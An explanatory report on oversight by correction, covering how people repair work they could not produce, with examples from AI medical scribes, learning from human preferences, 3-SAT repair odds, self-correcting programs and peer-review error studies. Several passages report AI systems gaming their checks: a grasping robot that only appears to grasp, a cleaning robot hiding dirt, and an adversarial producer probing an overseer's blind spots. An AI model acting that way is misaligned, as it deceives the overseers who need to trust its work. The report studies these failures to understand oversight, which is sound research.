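# Oversight of tasks that people can correct but cannot perform

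## Performing a task, judging it and repairing it

In oversight by correction, one party produces a draft and another looks for flaws in it and fixes them. Newspaper editors work this way, as do engineers who review their colleagues' code. This matters for AI safety because AI systems now write software and mathematical proofs for people who could not always have written them. The *overseer* is the person responsible for judging and correcting a system's work, and the *draft* is the output the overseer checks.

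A medical letter from 2026 shows how someone can correct work they could not have produced. After surgery for kidney stones, Rebecca Green read the letter that her urologist had sent to her family doctor. She had earlier agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes it up, document her first appointment. According to the letter, Green was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney, but she had never taken any. Green complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, though she could not work out exactly how the claim had got in (Gefen, *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, 2026).

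A patient can hardly write a specialist's account of her own kidney. On this one claim, though, Green knew better than the specialist, and her case helps to pull apart five abilities that people tend to run together:

- *Performing* the task means producing the work from scratch.
- *Noticing* means telling that something is wrong with a draft.
- *Locating* means telling where the flaw is.
- *Repairing* means changing the draft so that the flaw is gone.
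- *Confirming* means establishing that the repair worked and did no new damage.

Green noticed and located the flaw at the same time, when she read a sentence that she knew to be false. Anyone who can read could delete the claim about mushrooms, but the letter used it to explain the bleeding, so deleting it also removes the explanation. A urologist would have to judge whether the bleeding then needs another one. Green could confirm that the false claim was gone, but not that the account of her kidney was now right.

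Many patients report mistakes in the notes about their visits. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) sent a survey to 136,815 patients and received 29,656 responses. One in five patients who had read a visit note reported a mistake in it, and 40% of those patients thought the mistake was serious. These figures count what patients perceived as mistakes and don't show how many others they missed.

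The *detection rate* is the share of flawed drafts in which the overseer notices the flaw. The *repair rate* is the share of noticed flaws that the overseer then removes. Multiplying the two gives the share of flawed drafts that the overseer fixes. Suppose an overseer checks 100 drafts, 20 of which contain one flaw each, and notices 12 of the flaws and removes 9. The detection rate is 60% and the repair rate is 75%, so the overseer fixes 45% of the flawed drafts. Of the 11 that stay flawed, 8 had flaws that went unnoticed and 3 had flaws that the overseer noticed but failed to repair. The overseer may also report a flaw in one of the 80 correct drafts, which is a *false alarm*, and may then introduce an error while trying to correct it.

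### Six tasks around one summary

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made a finer division in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, for which they trained language models at OpenAI to criticise and improve summaries. Human labelers supplied the training examples, so the scheme describes what people do as well as what models do. It starts from a *base task*, which can be anything with a question and an answer, and builds five more tasks around it.

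Their example is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. At the end, the narrator thanks him by name, revealing that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question asks for a summary of the story's setting.

| Task | What one starts from | What one produces | On the Minecraft story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer | A summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom |
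| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A flaw, put into words | The summary ought to mention that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that deals with the critique | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |
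| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A better answer | No printed example; the writer would have to spot the missing video game unaided |

Critiqueability corresponds to noticing a flaw, except that the critic must also put the flaw into words, and people often notice flaws they can't describe. As Saunders and colleagues point out, anyone can tell cats from dogs, yet few could explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. Conditional refinement isolates the repair, since someone else has already found the flaw, while direct refinement combines noticing, locating and repairing it in one step.

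The table has no separate row for confirming. The paper mentions that one could ask the critiqueability question again about the new answer. When collecting their data, however, the researchers assumed that a labeler's last refinement had no flaws left, and that an answer which drew no critique had none either. This is a practical way to gather tens of thousands of examples, but it labels an answer as flawless whenever the labeler overlooked its remaining flaws.

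The Minecraft summary shows why confirming deserves separate attention. The refinement follows the critique exactly, adding five words and splitting a sentence in two. But most of the summary is still about the king's character and the narrator's curiosity, although the question was only about the setting.

The work a repair takes depends on the draft's *distance from a correct solution*, meaning the number of changes needed to reach the nearest one. A story has many acceptable summaries, for example, and a corrector only has to reach the one closest to the draft, while a person starting from a blank page has to find one without a draft to work from. This advantage shrinks as the distance grows. Labelers at OpenAI judged some answers too poor to refine meaningfully and marked them for complete rewriting. Correcting a draft that poor amounts to performing the task, so a person who cannot perform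 it can no longer help.

### Who can perform and who can repair

Someone may be able to perform a task, repair the result, do both, or do neither. If a pot of soup is bland, the cook can do both, by making the soup again or adding salt. A guest who has never cooked can taste that it is bland and add salt, and so can repair the soup without being able to make it. If the soup is burnt, the cook can make a fresh pot but cannot repair this one, because the burnt taste won't come out. The guest can do neither, despite noticing the burnt taste as quickly as the cook did.

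The two people are the same throughout and only the flaw has changed. Whether somebody can repair a kind of work therefore depends on the particular flaw as well as the person. Green's letter contained a false sentence that she could strike out and a gap in the medical reasoning that she could not fill.

Much of what people now call checking AI output is done by people who could have produced the work themselves. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, describes an error from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which an AI-written note recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. A doctor who catches that error could have written the whole note. She corrects drafts to save time, and could go back to writing notes herself if the drafts got too bad. The rest of this report is about people who lack that fallback because they can repair the work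 but could not have produced it.

### Four kinds of human input

Developers also train models on what people do with drafts, so the same abilities determine what a model can learn from its overseers. The four main kinds of human input to training require quite different things of the person.

A *demonstration* is an example of the task done correctly by a person, which a model learns to imitate. The person has to perform the whole task to produce one. A *comparison* is a judgement that one output is better than another, and the person making it does not have to write a better output.

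The best-known example of a task that people can judge but not perform is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. It comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour without necessarily being able to demonstrate it. People can see whether Hopper has flipped, even though they have no experience of flipping such a body by setting the forces at its joints.

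The training ran in a loop. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, or called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network then learned to score the robot's behaviour in a way that would account for the person's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the network gives to the two clips, the method assumes that

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

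If two clips have equal scores, the person has a predicted 50% chance of choosing either one. A two-point lead raises the chance of choosing the higher-scoring clip to about 88%. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Meanwhile, the robot practised by trial and error to raise its score, and the person received new clips to compare.

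After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the team took two hours to write a scoring formula by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip. The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so this result is little evidence of how outsiders would have done. For the standard robot and Atari tasks in the same paper, they mostly relied on contractors, who received only a sentence or two of instructions and took three to five seconds per comparison.

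*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) started from a video of such a backflip, but the performer was another simulated agent, which the researchers had trained on a hand-written formula. This method can supply a demonstration only if somebody has already solved the task by other means.

The people who judged the backflip clips could not perform the flip, nor could they repair a failed one by rewriting the forces so that the leg landed. Training worked anyway, which shows that a task can be overseen by people who can neither demonstrate nor correct it. Correction therefore needs an advantage over comparison as well as over demonstration. Its advantage over comparison is that it gives the model more information. A choice between two clips provides roughly one bit, which is how OpenAI counted its feedback, whereas a corrected draft shows the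 model what should have replaced the flaw.

Comparison, like correction, can fail when the overseer does not notice a flaw. In another experiment from the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is a *hidden flaw*, one that the overseer would not notice under the checks in use. Changing the checks can reveal such a flaw. OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, and the same evaluators could then see that the robot was not grasping the object.

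The third kind of input, a *critique*, describes in words what is wrong with a draft. The labelers who critiqued summaries had to describe one specific flaw at a time ("This answer could be better" was too broad), and they graded each flaw from minor to critical. Someone who is good at a task may not be good at critiquing it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of someone who smiles well in photographs but cannot say why another person's smile looks fake. With stories, however, finding fault with a poor plot is easier than writing a good one.

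A *correction* is a changed draft in which the overseer has tried, perhaps unsuccessfully, to remove a flaw. Making one requires knowing what belongs in the flaw's place, which a critique does not require. *Museum changes dinosaur display after 10-year-old spots error*, in The Week, reports that Charlie Edwards saw a sign in London's Natural History Museum that called a four-legged protoceratops an oviraptor. A child who knew only that an oviraptor walks on two legs could have offered the critique that the sign was wrong, but would have needed to know the word "protoceratops" to correct it.

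### Scalable oversight

AI researchers discuss these questions under the heading of scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases where proper evaluation takes too long to do often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, training would reward whatever a user would approve of after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so developers rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on these by sweeping the mess under the rug. The user is able to judge the cleaning, and to do it, but lacks the time.

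Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Under this definition, an overseer could have unlimited time and still be unable to supervise the system. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour to be evaluated. Some later work uses the term more narrowly, as when *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) applies it to the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. For people who repair what they could not produce, the fitting sense is close to Bowman's and covers methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

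Most of what is known about such methods comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The experiments often follow a design called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants and worse than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the result at the end. Computing a detection rate requires someone in the experts' role who knows about the flaws that the overseer missed.

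Bowman and colleagues list labels, reward signals and critiques as forms that supervision might take. They do not list corrected drafts, and there is a serious reason to doubt that these belong there. Saunders and colleagues observe that a person who edits an answer is directly giving an answer. It is therefore unclear whether edits can train a model to solve problems that people could not have solved themselves, and the theoretical argument behind Saunders and colleagues' work suggests that editing will become less useful as models become more powerful.

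Green's case is evidence against this, because her edit would have improved a letter that she could not have written. It raises the question of whether oversight by correction works for more tasks than oversight by demonstration, and whether it will continue to do so as AI becomes more capable. The letter was an easy case, because changing a few words would have removed the false claim, and the claim was clearly visible to the one reader who was certain to recognise it as false.

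## Why repairing can be easier than solving, and when it is not

People can sometimes repair work that they couldn't produce. A guest who has never cooked can fix a bland soup, for example. But this ability must be limited to some drafts, because someone who could repair every flaw in every draft could also perform the task. She could treat a blank page as a very bad draft and keep repairing it until it became a solution.

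The argument starts from a false assumption, because nobody can repair every flaw in every draft. Repair gets harder the further a draft is from a correct solution, and for one well-studied puzzle researchers can calculate how fast the chance of success falls.

### Fixing one complaint at a time

Computer scientists call the puzzle 3-SAT, short for 3-satisfiability. In a dinner-party version, the host must decide whether to serve each item. Each guest names three wishes and is content if the host grants at least one. Solving the puzzle means finding a menu that leaves every guest content.

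Suppose the host can serve any of nuts, fish, cheese and wine, and has invited three guests:

- Ana wants the host to serve fish, serve cheese or leave out nuts.
- Ben wants the host to leave out fish, serve cheese or serve wine.
- Cleo wants the host to serve nuts, serve fish or serve cheese.

The draft menu has only nuts on it. Ben and Cleo are content, but Ana is not. Her complaint is easy to notice, and it narrows the problem to three decisions, since reversing any one of them would satisfy her. But Ben complains if the host adds fish, and Cleo complains if the host removes the nuts. Only adding cheese satisfies everyone straight away.

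*A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart* (Schöning, 2002) analyses a method that Schöning had presented in 1999, which consists entirely of such repairs. It starts with a random menu. As long as some guest is unhappy, it picks an unhappy guest and reverses one of her three decisions at random. If it has not found a solution after 3n reversals, where n is the number of decisions, it starts again with a new random menu.

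Each reversal moves the draft one step closer to or further from any particular menu that leaves everyone content. An unhappy guest has none of her wishes, while that menu grants at least one, so the draft must differ from it on at least one of her three decisions. Reversing one of the three at random therefore has at least a 1 in 3 chance of bringing the draft a step closer to that menu, and at most a 2 in 3 chance of taking it a step further away.

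Let h be the chance that the draft ever gets one step closer than it is now. The next reversal may achieve this at once, with a chance of 1/3. Otherwise the draft is a step further away and has to gain two steps, which has a chance of h × h. So

h = 1/3 + (2/3)h².

This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. Schöning's proof gives 1/2, because a draft that moves away more often than it moves closer may never reach the solution. From distance d, the draft has to gain d steps, each with chance 1/2, so its chance of reaching the solution is (1/2)^d. That is 1 in 8 from distance 3 and about 1 in a billion from distance 30.

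These numbers explain the puzzle about the blank page. A random menu with 60 decisions gets about half of them wrong, which puts it at distance 30. Someone who mends complaints at random has a 1 in 8 chance of repairing a draft with three wrong decisions but almost no chance of repairing a typical random menu, even though she is equally skilled at mending a complaint in both cases.

The better draft helps so much because someone has already done most of the searching. Of the more than a billion billion possible menus, only 36,051 are within three changes of a given 60-decision draft.

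A computer can make up for poor odds by trying many random menus, because some happen to start unusually close to a solution. For 60 decisions, Schöning's method needs at most about 47 million starts on average, with up to 180 reversals each, which is feasible for a computer but not for a person.

The odds above are a guaranteed minimum, and many real puzzles have better odds. For instance, a host who wrongly adds fish for Ana can still satisfy Ben by adding wine. The odds also improve if the person making the repairs does better than chance. Suppose each change moves the draft closer to a solution with probability q. If q is below one half, Schöning's formula gives the chance of success as (q / (1 − q))^d. If q is above one half, the draft is certain to reach a solution eventually.

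| Chance that a change helps | Success from distance 3 | Success from distance 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in a billion |
| 40% | 30% | 1 in 190,000 |
| 45% | 55% | 1 in 410 |
| 60% | Certain, after 15 changes on average | Certain, after 150 changes on average |

People whose changes help more often than they harm can reach a good draft from any starting point, including a blank page, so they can also perform the task. People whose changes help slightly less often than they harm can repair good drafts but not produce them. The table assumes that the chance of helping stays the same however far a draft is from correct. This probably overstates people's ability, because they are likely to make worse changes when a draft is badly confused.

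More precise complaints make repair much easier. If each guest names only two wishes, a random reversal has at least an even chance of being right. Christos Papadimitriou found, in an earlier analysis that Schöning builds on, that the expected number of steps then grows only as the square of the number of decisions. Narrowing each complaint from three wishes to two is enough to make an impractical search manageable, so locating a flaw more exactly can matter as much as being good at fixing it.

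The number of visible flaws in a draft is a poor guide to how far it is from a correct solution. Suppose a clinic has booked 30 patients in consecutive slots, must see them in that order, and learns that the first will arrive one slot late. The schedule has one visible flaw, but fixing it means moving all 30 patients, because each one who moves takes the next one's slot.

### Programs that correct their own answers

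Repairing a 3-SAT assignment involves guessing, because an unsatisfied clause doesn't show which of its variables has the wrong value. But some tasks have enough structure that a person who cannot work out the answer can still correct it almost every time. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed this for programs that carry out certain calculations.

This example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 99, with counting starting again at 0 after 99, so that 60 + 50 = 10. A hidden rule f assigns each number a number in the same range. The overseer knows only that the rule is *linear*, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for any two numbers x and y. She has a program P that is supposed to apply the rule, but it gets 5 of the 100 inputs wrong, and she doesn't know which. She wants to know f(12), for which P gives 50.

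She picks a random number r, say 30, and asks P about 42 (12 + 30) and about 30. It gives 94 and 10. Because the rule is linear, f(42) − f(30) must equal f(12), so her corrected answer is 94 − 10 = 84. This is correct because the hidden rule was to multiply by 7.

She never had to rely on P's answer for 12. Since r is random, r and 12 + r are each equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so P has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most 10%. If she tries nine random numbers and takes the most common result, she can be wrong only if five or more trials fail, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

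In *Lecture 12*, Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) prove a general version of this for any program that is right on at least seven eighths of its inputs. The correction works for every input, even one the program always gets wrong.

With a rule this simple, the overseer could also ask for f(1), get 7, and do the multiplication herself. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that for correction to differ from performance, the corrector's own steps, excluding its calls to P, must take less time than any correct program for the function. A corrector that fast can't be computing the function itself. Such correctors exist for multiplying large whole numbers, among other tasks. The corrector splits each number into two random parts, has P multiply the parts in all four combinations, and does only simple steps such as adding and subtracting itself.

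The method works only when the answer to one question follows easily from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. It doesn't work for medical letters, because nobody can tell what is wrong with one patient's kidney from letters about other randomly chosen patients.

The method also needs errors to be rare across the whole range of inputs. They may fall on the inputs the overseer cares about, since she asks about random ones instead, but a program that is wrong half the time is of little use to her. P's answers must also not depend on her other questions. If P received both 42 and 30, it could subtract one from the other, infer that she was interested in 12, and give answers designed to mislead her.

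Finally, agreement between trials does not prove that the answer is right. If P multiplied by 8 every time, all nine trials would give 96. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore pair the corrector with a tester. One of its tests checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) for random numbers, and a program that always multiplies by 8 passes. Another checks whether the output rises by the right amount when the input rises by one, and that program fails. To run this second test, the overseer has to know how much the output should rise. For multiplication she does, since raising one factor by one must raise the product by the other factor.

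A program can pass most consistency checks while being mostly wrong. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong describe a function, due to Don Coppersmith, that passes the addition test 7 times out of 9 but agrees with the nearest linear rule on only a third of its inputs.

### What P versus NP says about checking

3-SAT belongs to a class of problems called NP. Roughly speaking, a problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, a host can check a menu by going through the guest list once. The class P contains the problems that a computer can quickly solve from scratch. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

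*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an example of a task that is much easier to check than to perform. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and publishes the result, finding the two primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

The argument about the blank page is mathematically sound for 3-SAT. A quick method that could repair every draft solution, however bad, could solve 3-SAT by starting from a random draft. Since 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, P would then equal NP. If P and NP differ, every quick repair method must fail on some drafts.

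P versus NP falls far short of showing that people will always find it easier to check an AI's work than to do it themselves, partly because "quickly" has a technical meaning in the theory. A method counts as quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. MIT's *Lecture 17* points out that this includes a method that takes n^24 steps, where n is the length of the input. With an input of length 10, a computer doing a billion steps per second would need about 30 million years. The theory also concerns the worst cases, while some methods with a terrible worst case run fast nearly all the time.

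A more important limit for oversight is that being in NP means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, not that it can quickly check that no solution exists. The host can prove that a good menu is possible by showing it to the guests, but when every menu fails, nobody knows a general way to prove it that is similarly short for every guest list. Pointing to a flaw in a draft is like showing the menu, but an overseer usually wants to know that the draft has no flaws, which is like proving that every menu fails.

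### Tasks that are easy or hard to check

Outside computer science, whether checking a result is easier than producing it depends heavily on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples of tasks where checking is easier and tasks where it is harder. The table below uses five of them and adds a column on repair, because a result that is easy to check can be hard to repair, and vice versa.

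| Task | Checking compared with producing (Wei) | Repairing a flaw once someone has found it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Much easier | Hard if later digits depend on the wrong one |
| A website like Instagram | Much easier | Usually takes an engineer |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | About the same work | Trivial, since the check produces the right digit |
| An essay full of factual claims | Can take longer | Often easy, by changing or deleting a claim |
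| A new diet | Can take years | Unclear, since a bad result may not show what to change |

Someone who finds two fives in the same row of a sudoku knows that something is wrong but not which five to remove. The host had the same difficulty with Ana's complaint. Most of the work in repairing the essay is finding the false claim.

Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether the website works properly. This is true for flaws that show up in ordinary use, such as photos that don't load, but a layperson can't see whether the site stores passwords safely.

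Preparation can make checking easier. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and test cases for code, which let people check answers they would otherwise struggle to judge. Proof-checking software can do something similar for mathematics. Someone still has to know enough to write the key, the tests or the formal statement, but that person does not have to be the overseer.

The comparison also changes when production gets faster, even if reviewing gets no harder. Martin Monperrus observes that AI can now generate a full scientific paper in minutes, while each submission takes up hours of reviewers' time. Checking a paper is still much less work than writing one without AI, but it now takes longer than generating one with AI.

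### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people are wrong to conclude from NP that checking is generally easier than solving. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier for those problems, and this is little evidence about others.

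His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word halts. Deciding whether a given program halts can be far harder, and no method gives the right answer for every program.

Several commenters thought this comparison unfair, because the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to handle any program. One suggested the cleaner example of multiplying two large primes. Anyone can do this, but someone given only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Cook's example uses the same arithmetic but has the opposite outcome. Checking is easy if the producer shares the two primes, but hard otherwise.

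Another commenter replied that an overseer can refuse to judge unclear cases. Suppose she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. She would need precise instruments to measure it, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, she can send back a program unless she can see that it will halt. Someone else suggested demanding a proof along with the program and rejecting any proof that is too hard to check.

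Many websites already follow this approach. They require users to write in a format simpler than raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. Users can't create some harmless pages in the simpler format, but the site can rule out harmful content much more easily.

An overseer who can edit can sometimes remove a flaw without finding out whether it was there, which makes repairing easier than noticing. If she can't tell whether a program halts, she can make sure it does by adding a counter that stops it after a million steps. Dairies do much the same when they pasteurise milk without first testing which batches contain harmful bacteria. But the counter may also cut off a useful calculation that needed two million steps.

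The objection to asking for another draft was that the producer may be an adversary looking for cases that will fool the overseer, in which case every new request gives it another chance. Suppose that each flawed draft has a 2% chance of looking fine to her. If an adversary can submit 50 of them, and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get through. Rejecting unclear drafts protects her only if the drafts that look clear to her really are clear. This strategy works well when the producer is careless or confused, but much less well when it is searching for her blind spots.

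The commenter who had proposed asking again conceded that an attacker has an advantage, since a defender must watch the whole program while the attacker needs only one weak spot. But if someone else points out that spot, the overseer only has to check the claim, which is usually much easier than finding it herself. The commenter had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had explained it.

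The opposing side answered that this is weak evidence, because if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise even after an explanation, people would mostly fail to notice them. The commenter replied that in software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. That is a good reply for flaws with a quick and visible effect, but it doesn't help with Wei's diet, where a demonstration would take years.

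Another commenter raised two problems that would remain even with a perfect supply of valid complaints. First, fixing one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left. Second, fixes that are easy to make separately can conflict, as with the guests. A medical test can avoid false positives by declaring everyone healthy, or avoid missing anyone by declaring everyone ill, but a test that avoids both errors is very hard to make.

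In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his argument to everyday goods. He says Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper, believes that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks most of the things in his house are worse than they could be in ways that buyers don't notice. One commenter objected that it is easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth replied that he might not notice that a chair or desk puts his neck at a bad angle until it hurts hours later.

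Another commenter pointed out that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. Judging a chair properly may be difficult but still much easier than building a better one. This weakens Wentworth's case against the claim that checking is easier than producing. But an overseer who is far from being able to produce a draft may also be unable to check it, even if checking is considerably easier.

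Wentworth also argues that most real problems are not in NP. He can't write down an exact test for whether a fridge is the best one for him, because he doesn't fully know his own long-term values. Even a proof that it was the best would not help, since he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. A commenter replied that choosing a fridge is not a formal problem, so it makes little sense to place it inside or outside NP. That correction is fair, but the overseer can still only check a draft against a standard that she can apply, whether by writing it down or by recognising it when she sees it.

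Some commenters thought Wentworth was claiming that all important properties are hard to check. He replied that one such property was enough for his argument. If an AI system must have a certain property for people to survive it, and people can't verify that property, they can't safely leave it to AI to make the system safe. Rebutting this argument would require a way to check that property or, as with the step counter, to guarantee it without checking, even if many other properties are easy to check.

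## Noticing errors in texts, papers and proofs

Researchers have measured how often people notice flaws in school essays, medical papers and short proofs. Many of these readers could have written the work themselves, so the results also show how much that ability helps them notice flaws.

### Detecting a problem and diagnosing it

Some of the earliest evidence comes from research on how writers revise. In 1987 John Hayes, Linda Flower and their colleagues published a model of revision. The writer first decides what the revision should achieve, then reads the text to evaluate it as well as to understand it. She may notice a problem (*detect* it) and may also identify what kind of problem it is (*diagnose* it). She then chooses whether to ignore the problem, rewrite the passage or revise the existing text.

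A reader who stumbles over the sentence "When the plumber rang my father, he was furious" has detected a problem. She has diagnosed it once she sees that "he" could mean either man. Replacing "he" with "the plumber" or "my father" would make the sentence clear, but she needs to know who was furious to choose correctly.

A good writer who finds a paragraph muddled can often fix it without knowing exactly what is wrong, by working out what it was meant to convey and writing it again. An overseer who couldn't have written the paragraph has to diagnose the problem precisely enough to fix it with a small change.

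Whether people notice an error also depends on who wrote the text. In 1982 Bartlett found that children often overlooked unclear references in their own stories, such as a "he" that could mean either of two boys, but were much better at finding them in somebody else's text. The writer knows which boy she meant, so the sentence seems clear to her.

A later study, *Children's revision of textual flaws*, found a smaller gap. Researchers gave children passages with inserted errors, presented as submissions to a class newspaper. Second-graders revised a third of the errors, while fourth- and fifth-graders revised three-quarters. Fifth-graders then wrote and revised a story of their own, and they revised their own errors at a somewhat lower rate than the inserted ones. The children who wrote better stories also revised more errors, especially the inserted ones. Good reading may explain part of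 this link between writing and revising, because children who understood more of what they read also revised better.

### Reading what the author meant to write

Adults have trouble with their own writing too. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, gave people 30 minutes to write an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, each person proofread either their own essay or somebody else's for errors such as "like" instead of "life" in "The best part of student like is socializing". People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others.

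Some familiarity with a text can make its errors easier to see. A third group first read an error-free version of another person's essay and then proofread the version with errors, and they did better than people who had no preview. They had learned from the preview what the text should say, without becoming as familiar with it as its author was. After repeating the experiment with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading, the researchers concluded that authors do badly because they know their texts extremely well, and probably not because there is anything special about having written them.

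An overseer who checks somebody else's draft therefore has one advantage over the person who produced it. Having seen a correct version would be a much larger advantage, but she usually hasn't, because if one existed she could use it instead of the draft. She may still know what the correct version of certain sentences would be. Rebecca Green, for example, could check what her medical letter said about mushrooms without seeing a correct version, because she knew she had never taken them.

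Typing errors are also unusually easy to recognise, since any fluent reader knows that "student like" is wrong. Problems with the structure of a text are harder to recognise. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* tested university students of English at the beginning and end of a one-semester writing course that trained them to review each other's work. By the end they found more surface errors and raised far fewer false alarms, but they were no better at identifying problems with the text as a whole.

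### Planted errors in medical papers

Before a journal publishes a paper, it usually sends the manuscript to other researchers, who look for weaknesses. Some researchers have tested how many errors these reviewers notice by planting errors in papers and sending them out for review.

Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Knowing who had written the paper or having to sign their reports made no difference to the number they found.

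A larger trial had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing at least two-thirds each time.

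Most of these reviewers could do the kind of work they were checking. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, journals usually draw their reviewers from researchers who have much the same skills as the people whose work they check. Being able to run a clinical trial evidently doesn't ensure that someone will notice most of the flaws in another person's trial.

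The reviewers who rejected the papers listed more errors than the others did. One would expect the opposite if reviewers had noticed more errors than they wrote down, mainly because a single fatal error was enough to recommend rejection. The most commonly reported error was biased randomisation, meaning that the way the trial assigned patients could favour one treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not. Many of the reviewers who were willing to see the paper published had apparently missed this basic flaw.

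Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) first reported the trial, which randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. According to Cochrane, trained reviewers then found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors in a paper, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, notes that the gain was no longer apparent six months later.

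Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, but reviewers also miss many real errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

Readers also differ in which flaws they notice. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on each, and looked for discrepancies that had no viable explanation in the report. They and a senior colleague eventually agreed on 479. Of these, 299 had been noticed by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two and 69 by all three. The senior colleague added the other 33.

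By these counts, a single scientist found 46% of the 479 discrepancies on average, any two together found about 72%, and all three found 93%. The true percentages are lower if all four people missed some discrepancies, and nobody knows how many they missed. Still, a second competent reader can catch many of the flaws that the first misses.

A paper's conclusion can affect how many errors readers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether they reported a positive main result or no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower scores, though the methods were identical. An overseer may likewise look less hard for flaws in a draft that reaches the conclusion she hoped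 for.

### Whether better researchers make better reviewers

Journals seem unable to identify their best reviewers by looking at their careers, which suggests that noticing flaws is not mostly a by-product of being good at research. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied 306 experienced reviewers who wrote 2,856 reviews for a specialty journal over four years. Editors rated the quality of each review, and Callaham and Tercier checked whether the ratings were related to factors such as academic rank, formal training in statistics, and having led a research project. Most of these factors were unrelated to the ratings, and *Peer Review* summarises the study as finding that no identifiable type of training or experience predicted how well a reviewer performed.

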